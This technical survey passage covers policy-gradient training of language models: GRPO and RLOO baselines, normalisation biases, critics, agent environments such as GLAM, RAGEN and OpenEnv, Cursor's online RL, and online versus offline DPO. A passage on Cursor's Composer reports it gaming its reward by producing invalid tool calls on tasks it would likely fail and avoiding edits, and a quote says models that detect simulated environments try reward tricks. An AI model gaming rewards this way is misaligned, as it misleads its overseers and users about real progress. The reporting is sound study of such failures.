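| RLOO | Mean of the other seven attempts | 0.86 / −0.29 | 0 |
| PPO, first token | Critic's prediction | 0.80 / −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Group mean only | Mean of all eight attempts | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0 |
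| GRPO | Mean of all eight, then division by the standard deviation | 1.73 / −0.58 | 0 |

The group mean includes the attempt's own reward, which violates the condition in the baseline proof. This has little effect, because multiplying the differences from the group mean by $n/(n-1)$ gives exactly RLOO's advantages, as Liu and colleagues show, and the learning rate can absorb that constant.

### When every attempt gets the same reward

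If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every difference from the mean is 0. The advantages multiply the gradient, so the group contributes nothing to the update except through a KL penalty, if there is one. The standard deviation is also 0, so GRPO's formula divides zero by zero and produces invalid numbers, which Lambert lists among common bugs. Implementations prevent this by adding a small constant to the standard deviation.

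If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that all eight attempts in a group succeed or all eight fail is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This is 10% for $p = 0.25$, 66% for $p = 0.05$ and 92% for $p = 0.01$, and it is equally high for tasks that the model almost always solves. Most of the computation on very hard or very easy tasks is therefore wasted. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This fills each batch with useful groups, but the model still has to generate the discarded attempts.

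With a critic, PPO can still get a learning signal when all eight attempts at a task fail. If the critic predicted a reward of 0.2, each failure was worse than expected, so PPO makes all eight attempts less probable. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the prediction was. If the model had no chance of solving the task, the 0.2 was an error and the update is noise.

### Biases from the standard deviation and from length

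Dividing by the standard deviation gives some questions more weight than others. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. For rewards of 1 and 0 the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is smallest when a question is nearly always or nearly never solved. In a large group, and leaving length aside, the expected update for a question becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

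so training maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate. Raising one question from 0% to 10% adds 0.64 to this quantity, and raising another from 45% to 55% adds only 0.20, although both improve the success rate equally. For any single question the direction is still right. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that GRPO recovers the direction of the policy gradient as the group grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The distortion lies in how the update combines different questions.

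The second bias comes from dividing by $|y_i|$, because the policy gradient sums over tokens rather than averaging them. Suppose two wrong attempts both have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token gets a penalty of 0.0058 in the short attempt and 0.00058 in the long one. The update therefore favours long answers among the wrong ones, and short answers among the correct ones, where each token of a short answer gets a larger reward.

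Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which leaves out the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of the response length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward began to level off, which didn't happen under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was similar. All five open-source PPO implementations they examined also divided by response length, including some that predate GRPO.

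This controlled comparison is better evidence than the length of wrong answers alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that incorrect answers tended to be longer than correct ones under GRPO, but harder questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's wrong answers were 1.65 times as long as its correct ones, but the ratio was already 1.67 in the base model.

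DAPO instead corrects for length by dividing the sum over a group by the group's total number of tokens. This gives every token in a group the same weight, but a token in a group of long answers still counts for less than one in a group of short answers. Dividing by a constant also removes this difference between groups. But removing both of GRPO's normalisations makes the gradients noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

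Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Ge, Liang and Yin (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that doing so adapts the step size to each question, and they prove that it speeds convergence under certain conditions. But in their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, the results of the different normalisations were statistically indistinguishable. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little difference in short runs at 1 billion parameters. Dr. GRPO led standard GRPO by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, which is about the normal variation between runs.

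The case for removing the division by the standard deviation is stronger when rewards are continuous, because the size of a difference between rewards then carries information. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which trains models to answer at random with stated probabilities, omits the division because the size of the advantage measures how far the model is from its target. With pass-or-fail rewards, the choice mostly affects how much weight very hard and very easy questions get.

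### Critics in 2026

Researchers began using critics again in 2026, mainly for long tasks in which each rollout takes a lot of compute. In July, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) described SAO, which uses a critic and one attempt per prompt. When a method instead samples a group of attempts at the same prompt, it cannot train on the group until the slowest attempt finishes, and by then the policy may have changed several times. SAO can train on each attempt as soon as it finishes.

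On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, SAO raised a model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the same clipping rule. On the 2025 AIME, a model trained with SAO scored 97.3%, but 79.8% when a running average of each prompt's recent rewards replaced the critic, so the critic contributed much of the gain. The developers also used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

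These results depended on training the critic differently. Hou and colleagues update it twice for every policy update and freeze its attention layers. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary critics often predict values outside the possible range of rewards, so they confine the predictions to that range and train the critic on the final score alone. With one response per prompt, their method matched or exceeded a comparison method that used groups of 16, for the same total number of responses. They also tried giving the critic the reference answer, which the policy never sees. *Le Critique* and *Privy to the Foil* (2026) develop the same idea. The baseline proof still holds with this extra information, because the information does not depend on which token the model samples next.

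Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. They explain the trade-off by how closely the estimated gradient points in the true direction, on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of rollouts in a batch, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the cosine between the estimator's average direction and the true gradient. A critic usually lowers $\nu$, which helps most in small batches, but its errors can also lower $c$, which a larger batch cannot correct.

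The experiments broadly followed this pattern. On tasks that a model solves by typing commands into a terminal, PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points with batches of 128 and 512 rollouts. With 2,048 rollouts, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute. PPO with 128 rollouts matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Wei and colleagues trained each terminal setting only once, so the exact batch size at which GRPO becomes the better choice is uncertain.

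*EVPO* (2026) proposes testing the critic during a training run by measuring its explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for. The critic reduces noise compared with a constant baseline if this figure is positive, and adds noise if it is negative.

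## Training inside an environment: text games, software tools and live products

Policy gradients work in any environment that returns replies and rewards. Researchers began with text games, where rollouts take little compute and success is easy to check. They now also use browsers, terminals and code repositories, and at least one company trains its model on customers' reactions.

### GLAM: choosing among six commands

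A model that has only read text may use the word "key" correctly without knowing what a key does in a particular game. In 2023 Carta and colleagues introduced GLAM (Grounded Language Models) to test whether a model could learn this through trial and error inside the game.

The game BabyAI-Text takes place in a room laid out as a grid, with eight objects irrelevant to the task. At each step the software describes in words the part of the room the agent can see. The agent has six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle, which opens a door. Its task may be to go to an object, pick one up, put one next to another, do two things in a given order, or find the key to a locked door. The prompt lists the commands, the goal, the last three observations and the two actions between them.

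The model never writes a command. Instead, the software computes the probability that the model would write each of the six, by multiplying token probabilities, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid p) = \frac{P(a \mid p)}{\sum_{a'} P(a' \mid p)}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $P(a \mid p)$ is the probability that the model would write command $a$. If the model gives "go forward" a probability of 0.03 and all six commands together 0.10, the agent goes forward with probability 0.03/0.10 = 0.3, because only the six commands count. This rules out invalid commands and uses what the model learned in pretraining. But the network has to score every command at every step, so the computation per step grows with the number of commands.

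Carta and colleagues used PPO to train Flan-T5, an open model with 780 million parameters. For the critic, they added a value head, a small network on top of the language model that outputs the predicted return. Training lasted 1.5 million steps, and they repeated it four times.

Average success reached 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. Two other agents were still below 20% at the end. One was a conventional agent for text games with about a million parameters, and the other was a Flan-T5 that had not been pretrained, apart from its token embeddings. A third, which received the grid as symbols instead of text, reached almost 40%. The Flan-T5 without pretraining is the most useful comparison because it had nearly the same architecture and the same amount of practice. It chose commands using a separate output for each one instead of token probabilities, but it also failed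 when it used token probabilities. In this game, most of the speed of learning came from pretraining.

Carta and colleagues also compared online training with behavioural cloning, which trains a model to imitate recorded rollouts. On the task of going to an object, the online model succeeded 82% of the time after 400,000 steps. A Flan-T5 that imitated 400,000 steps by a scripted bot, which never failed, reached 73%. Another that imitated the online model's rollouts reached 69%, and random commands succeeded 30% of the time. The 99% confidence interval for the bot's imitator ran from 66% to 80%, so the size of the online model's lead is uncertain. One plausible reason for the lead is that a perfect bot's recordings contain no mistakes to recover from. When the objects and their colours were given invented names, the online model fell 8 points to 74% and the bot's imitator fell 10 points to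 63%. The model that had imitated online rollouts scored 70%, so it lost nothing.

The model's learned behavior depended heavily on the wording of the commands. Replacing them with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", cut success by 87%, to 12%. With the whole game in French, success on the task of going to an object was 2%, even though Flan-T5 can translate simple sentences. An agent with no preference among the commands would have scored 30%, so training must have left the model with preferences that were harmful in French. Carta and colleagues suggest that too many familiar words had changed at once.

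GLAM showed that online reinforcement learning could improve a pretrained model as an agent. But it used one small text world and a model that only ranked six given options. It left open whether such training would work when the model had to reason and write its own commands.

### RAGEN and the echo trap

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models that write their reasoning followed by one or more commands, using three small games and a simulated online shop, WebShop. In Bandit, the model chooses between two slot-machine arms with names such as "Teacher" and "Engineer". In Sokoban, it pushes boxes, and a bad push may be impossible to undo. In Frozen Lake, it crosses slippery ice. A Qwen-2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters played the games, and one with 3 billion used the shop. For each batch, the model made 16 attempts from each of eight starting positions, with at most five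 turns per attempt.

Success on Bandit and Sokoban rose at first and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO. Early in training, the model's reasoning about the bandit's arms varied, but later it repeated the same phrases almost word for word. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. If one phrasing happens to earn a reward, the update makes it more probable, so the next batch contains more of it and fewer alternatives to compare it with. Online training is vulnerable to this because the model generates its own training data. On WebShop, where the model already earned high rewards at the start, performance kept improving under both algorithms.

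Some warning signs appeared before the collapse. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards among attempts fell sharply at update 40, while the average reward held up until about update 90. The size of the gradient later jumped, and recovery was unlikely after that.

The remedy was to train only on the starting positions where rewards varied most, a stricter version of the filter in DAPO. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from update 100 to update 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. The final recipe kept only the top 25%, removed the KL penalty and let the probabilities of successful tokens rise further before clipping.

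The model's reasoning also got shorter, shrinking in Sokoban from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates. A model trained to act without reasoning did about as well, solving 20.7% of puzzles compared with 21.5% for the model that reasoned. Some attempts earned high rewards even though their reasoning was incoherent or did not match the game, so rewarding success alone did little to favour sound reasoning. These results come from a small model with low success rates, so they are weak evidence about larger models.

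A follow-up covering several model sizes found a related failure. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe template collapse, in which the reasoning stays varied but no longer depends on the task. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, does not detect it. If $X$ is the text the model has read and $Z$ the reasoning it writes, then

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The last term measures how varied the reasoning is for a given input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it. If a model answers every puzzle with one of ten stock paragraphs, chosen uniformly at random, $H(Z \mid X)$ is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. That value suggests varied reasoning, but $I(X;Z)$ is zero because the choice of paragraph doesn't depend on the puzzle.

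To estimate the mutual information, the software calculates how probable each piece of reasoning is under every prompt in the batch, then checks whether the probability is highest under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, a model that ignores its input would pass this check 1.6% of the time. One such measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final success across runs, while entropy had a slightly negative correlation.

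Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to groups of attempts that all get nearly the same reward. These groups contribute little to the policy gradient, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, a small reward for varied output, still act on them with the same strength regardless of the prompt. If such groups dominate a batch, the update mostly favours reasoning that is varied and close to the reference policy, whether or not it fits the task. Gradient measurements supported this explanation, since the part due to reward grew with the spread of rewards while the part due to the penalty and bonus stayed flat. Filtering out prompts with low reward variance made reasoning depend more on the input and improved success in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution.

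### AgentGym-RL: five environments

*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied multi-turn training to Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, without first training them on demonstrations. The environments included BabyAI, which GLAM had also used, but unlike in GLAM, the model wrote its own reasoning and actions. The table gives success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model.

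| Environment | Task | Before training | After training | With a growing turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Navigate and handle objects | 66.67% | 92.22% | 96.67% |
| TextCraft | Craft items from recipes | 42.00% | 89.00% | 91.00% |
| SciWorld | Carry out simulated experiments | 1.50% | 50.50% | 57.00% |
| Deep Search | Answer questions with a search engine | 18.75% | 34.00% | 38.25% |
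| WebArena | Use copies of real websites | 9.76% | 22.00% | 26.00% |

For the results in the last column, Xi and colleagues started training with a low limit on turns per attempt and raised it in stages. They did this because, on the search tasks, a limit of ten turns gave faster progress at first than a limit of five, but training soon collapsed. With a limit of five, training was stable but levelled off early.

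Gains were largest in the simulated worlds, which have clear rules and consistent feedback. Gains on websites were smaller and less certain. Judging by the reported percentages, there were only about 50 web test tasks, so each success adds two points. The trained model often reached the right page and then clicked and scrolled needlessly. In SciWorld, its success at finding specified things rose from zero to 89%, but it still failed every task that required mixing chemicals, while OpenAI's o3 solved 40% of them.

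The trained model beat every commercial model in the comparison on BabyAI and SciWorld. However, it was tested in the same environments it had trained in, and Xi and colleagues list transfer to unfamiliar environments and tools as an open problem. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a small model can specialise than that it has become a better agent in general.

Much of the work went into the environments. TextCraft had a memory leak that eventually crashed long runs, so Xi and colleagues had to rewrite part of TextCraft. In WebArena, they reset every site after each attempt so that changes made in one attempt would not affect the next.

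### Connecting models to software

OpenEnv is an attempt to make environments reusable. A training program calls `reset()` to start a task and `step()` to submit an action. Each `step()` call returns an observation, a reward and a signal for whether the task is over, while `state()` returns the environment's current state. The environment runs on its own server, so the same training program can work with a word game or a calendar. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), a committee that includes Meta-PyTorch, Nvidia and Hugging Face has coordinated the project since June. OpenEnv standardises how environments run and leaves reward design to other software.

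A task can be poorly defined even when its environment uses a common interface. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes Calendar Gym, an environment where an agent schedules meetings. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave each calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% when it described the calendars in ordinary language.

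The maintainers also report a bug in an environment where a model painted pictures by writing code. If the program that rendered a painting timed out, the attempt got a reward of zero, as though the painting were bad. If one of eight equally good attempts times out and gets 0 while the others get 1, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and the others 0.38, so the update makes a good painting less likely. The developer fixed this by excluding timed-out attempts from the group.

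Commercial coding agents present another difficulty because they run the interaction loop themselves, which ordinary training software is not built to handle. In GLAM, the training program ran this loop by asking the model for an action and passing it to the game. In products such as Claude Code and Codex, a program called the harness runs the loop. The harness assembles the model's prompts, calls the model when it needs output, runs the model's commands and decides what stays in the model's context.

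*OpenForgeRL* (2026) solves this with a proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the model. The harness sends requests to the proxy as it would to an ordinary model service. The proxy returns the model's output and records the exchange in a form that standard training software can use. Each rollout runs in its own container, and the harness needs no redesign. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* includes a tutorial on training the coding agent OpenCode in a similar way.

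Developers can then train one model in several harnesses. Forge, the training system in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), treats everything outside the model's text generation as the environment, including the code that manages its context and memory. The same repository is therefore a different decision problem in each harness, because the model's observations and tools differ. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes software that keeps task, harness and container separate, so developers can combine them freely.

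Hugging Face argues that commercial models are skilled partly because they are trained in their own harnesses, and that open models also need training in harnesses because their users choose many different ones. This is plausible, but the article does not measure the gain.

The models have grown as well. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three thousand times as many as the Flan-T5 model in GLAM. Kimi K3 had already had extensive reinforcement learning for coding, but further training raised its score from 44.2% to 50.0% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode and from 21.5% to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.

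### Users as the environment

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains some of its models on what its users do, because a container can reproduce a programmer's files and tools but not the programmer. Its Tab model predicts the user's next edit and suggests it; the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes the method. At the time, the model was handling over 400 million requests a day.

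In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

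Cursor keeps its data on-policy by releasing each new version of the model to users and collecting their reactions before the next update. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, given the same number of opportunities, and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. The comparison was between two versions of the product, so other changes may have contributed.

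Cursor extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits whole projects. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported a training cycle of about five hours, which included turning billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updating the weights, and testing the new version for regressions before release. Cursor compared versions on real work by giving them to different groups of users. The new version brought modest gains: Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%.

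Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid tool call, and the model began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The discarded attempts produced no update, but each penalty for a valid failed attempt shifted probability from that attempt to all others, including those with invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less often, and changed the reward.

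Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users, who complain when the work does not get done. That holds for faults users notice soon, but Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so a bug that surfaces a month later would not lower its reward. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model in simulated training can sometimes detect that its environment is fake, and then tries tricks to raise its reward.

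### Learning that continues after release

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. In their view, human data are running out as a source of improvement in fields such as mathematics and coding, and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. They propose that an agent's experience should continue for years, so that it can keep adapting and pursue long-term goals.

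Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of actions. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it judges the cake in advance, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. Tab's reward is closer to the expert's rating, since users usually accept a suggestion before running the code. A reward based on whether an edit is still in the project later depends more on consequences.

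Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof checker. This is strong evidence that a system can learn from data it generates itself when there is a reliable way to check that data. It is weaker evidence that a system can learn from a lifelong stream of experience, because a proof checker is a closed environment with an exact reward, like the games where reinforcement learning succeeded earlier. The gains in AgentGym-RL also came from separate, resettable attempts, not from one continuous stream.

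Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue against simulators in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They say the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation, so an agent will always meet situations that its training did not cover. Engineers can improve a simulator, but then progress depends on people noticing its errors. The interviewer objects that some self-driving companies have trained mostly in simulation with good results. Javed accepts that simulation is useful but wants agents to build and correct their own simulators.

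Sutton complains that once today's language models are in use, "the weights never change". A model may keep notes about a user or adapt within a conversation, which Silver and Sutton counted as a form of learning in 2025, but its policy for everyone else remains the same. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described most providers in 2025 as training on fixed data sets or paid labels and releasing a new model every few months. In most research on language models, "online" therefore describes only the training run, and users receive fixed weights. Composer comes closer to continual learning, but its weights also stay fixed between releases, and each update pools the reactions of many users.

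## Fixed data and fresh data: what online training adds

Cursor could have logged its users' reactions once and trained on that log for months, which would have been far simpler than releasing a new model every two hours. Online training needs new rollouts throughout the run, and for an agent each rollout also needs a working environment. Classical theory gives one reason to train online despite the extra work, and experiments with language models since 2024 have added other reasons but also raised some doubts.

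### Online and on-policy are different distinctions

A whole training run is either online or offline, while its data can be on-policy for one update and off-policy for the next. Online training and on-policy data usually go together, because a fixed data set no longer matches the policy after the first update. But online training can use slightly off-policy data, as R1-Zero's did, and offline training can begin on-policy if the starting model generated the data set.

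| Method | New data during the run? | Match between data and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | No | Off-policy: people or another model wrote the demonstrations |
| DPO | No | Off-policy, except at the first update if the starting model wrote the responses |
| Iterated DPO | Yes, in rounds | On-policy when a round begins, then increasingly off-policy |
| PPO | Yes | On-policy at the first step on each batch, slightly off-policy after that |
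| GRPO | Yes | As for PPO; fully on-policy with one update per batch |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses that a judge has ranked. In the iterated version, the updated model generates new pairs for each round.

### Why imitation can fail on long tasks

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much worse an imitator can perform than the expert it copies. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the imitator picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. They proved that the imitator's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$, and in the worst case this gap grows with the square of $T$.

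$T$ is squared because $\varepsilon$ measures the imitator's error rate only in states the expert visits. One mistake can lead to a state that the demonstrations never include, where nothing limits the error rate, and the imitator may then incur the maximum loss at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and it can lead to losses over as many as $T$ steps.

Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers, so the mistaken step and every later one count as failed. The expected number of failed steps is 0.53 over 10 steps and 1.97 over 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. For an imitator with the same error rate that always recovered at the next step, the expected number would be only 0.10 over 10 steps and 0.20 over 20.

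Quadratic growth therefore requires losses that add up over the task and mistakes that are hard to undo. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, the loss can't exceed the probability of making any mistake, which is at most $T\varepsilon$. In the example, that probability is 18% for 20 steps.

Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, published a remedy in 2011. The imitator acts, the expert labels each state the imitator reaches with the right action, and the labeled states are added to the training data. The loss then grows only linearly with $T$, if the expert can recover from a mistake with limited further loss. Reinforcement learning also trains on the states that the policy reaches, but it uses a score instead of an expert's label. GLAM's lead over its cloned agents is consistent with this account.

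Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that the argument carries over to ordinary text generation. A language model can only append tokens, so seeing its own mistakes does not teach it to recover unless it can backtrack. Agents often can, by restoring a file or rerunning a failed command, and a model that reasons at length can correct itself in writing. The classical argument is therefore more relevant to long agentic tasks than to short answers.

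### DPO: a policy trained directly on preferences

DPO, which dates from 2023, starts from the same objective as RLHF with a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, shows, the best possible policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by an exponential of its reward:

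$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The loss for training a reward model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

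$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training needs no separate reward model and no new rollouts, but the loss depends only on how probable the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. If the preferred response becomes half as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss still falls, and the lost probability goes to responses that no judge has seen.

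Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, in *From r to Q*, showed that DPO also has a token-level reading. Let $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ be the state and action values under the best policy, with future KL costs subtracted. For each token, that policy satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Because a token determines the next state, $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. Subtracting $V^*(s_t)$ from both sides and summing over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt's value cancels too, which gives the DPO loss. A model that minimises this loss perfectly has therefore learned a Q-function, because the change in its logits equals $Q^*/\beta$, up to a constant for each state.

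In the multiplication example, the reference policy writes the final "8" with probability 0.7. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reward of 1 for the right answer, the best policy writes it with probability 0.945. The left side of the equation is $0.5 \ln(0.945/0.7) = 0.15$, which is the advantage of that token after subtracting the KL penalty. DPO can thus assign credit to individual tokens even though the judge compared whole responses. But the cancellation requires that tokens alone determine the next state. If a tool or a user can reply in several ways, the sum also contains a term for how much better or worse than expected the replies were. This term differs between two rollouts, so it does not cancel.

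### The same preferences, used offline and online

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions and the optimisation is perfect. Sampling more responses from the model also adds no information about what people prefer, because both methods start from the same human comparisons.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed in a controlled comparison that the online and offline methods performed differently in practice. A model with 11 billion parameters stood in for the human judge and relabelled four public preference data sets. The offline method trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on these labels. The online method used the labels to train a preference model, which then ranked fresh pairs of responses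 from the policy as it changed. Both methods used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO that uses a squared error.

The online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their peak win rate was higher on all four data sets. The researchers had tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so uneven tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. They then tested several other explanations.

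| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on all the online data, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on a set of chatbot comparisons |
| The fixed responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Win rate stayed low |
| The pairwise loss is at fault | Imitate the better response in each pair | Gap remained on most tasks, but shuffled online data closed it |
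| The policy is too small | Use 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

Offline policies were better than online policies at distinguishing good responses from bad ones, but they generated worse responses. When used to classify the preference data, offline policies picked the preferred response 60% to 70% of the time, while online policies picked it slightly less than half the time. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy had little relation to win rate. Training also made the preferred responses less probable, which the pairwise loss permits, and this drop was largest in the offline runs.

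Swamy and colleagues offer an explanation based on the gap between generating and verifying. If good summaries are easier to recognise than to write, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited comparisons. Online training then only has to search among policies that do well by that rule, whereas DPO has to find the policy directly. This explanation agrees with one of Tang and colleagues' measurements, in which separate preference models classified pairs more accurately than policies of the same size. However, it remains a hypothesis, tested mainly on summarisation with small models.

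### How fresh the data need to be

Later experiments confirmed the gap but showed that the data need not be perfectly fresh. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and varied how often they copied the updated weights to the model that generates responses. The first column of results gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and the second gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges answers to general requests.

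| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new weights every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

On mathematics, a delay of 100 updates did no measurable harm, and the model answered 58.9% of problems correctly. Tang and colleagues had similarly found that performance held up when they shuffled their online data only slightly. Never refreshing the data did hurt performance. Online DPO matched or beat GRPO, so the choice between these two losses mattered less than the choice between fixed and fresh data.

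Fresh data may not be the best choice at every stage. In experiments with two rounds of DPO, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that preference pairs from other models worked better than the model's own pairs early in alignment, but worse later. One plausible reason is that a weak model's own pairs contain too few good responses to learn from.

### How coverage improves from round to round

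Data coverage is how well a data set includes the responses that a good policy would give. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse how coverage changes during iterated DPO. Let $C$ measure the worst coverage at the start. Roughly, $C$ is the number of samples from a poorly matched policy that carry as much information as one sample from the target policy ($\pi^*$ in the DPO derivation).

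The first batch comes from the starting model and covers the target poorly. But if it contains more than about $C$ pairs, it narrows the estimate to a region around the target where every policy covers the target better. The next batch comes from a policy in that region, so each pair is more informative and the region shrinks again. The error falls by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

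To bring the policy's parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the target, starting from a distance of at most $R$, the two approaches need about this many pairs:

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln \frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this comes to 100 million pairs offline and 250,000 on-policy, ignoring constants, further logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. Poor coverage increases the number of pairs needed to reach full precision offline, but on-policy it adds to the number only while the estimate is still rough.

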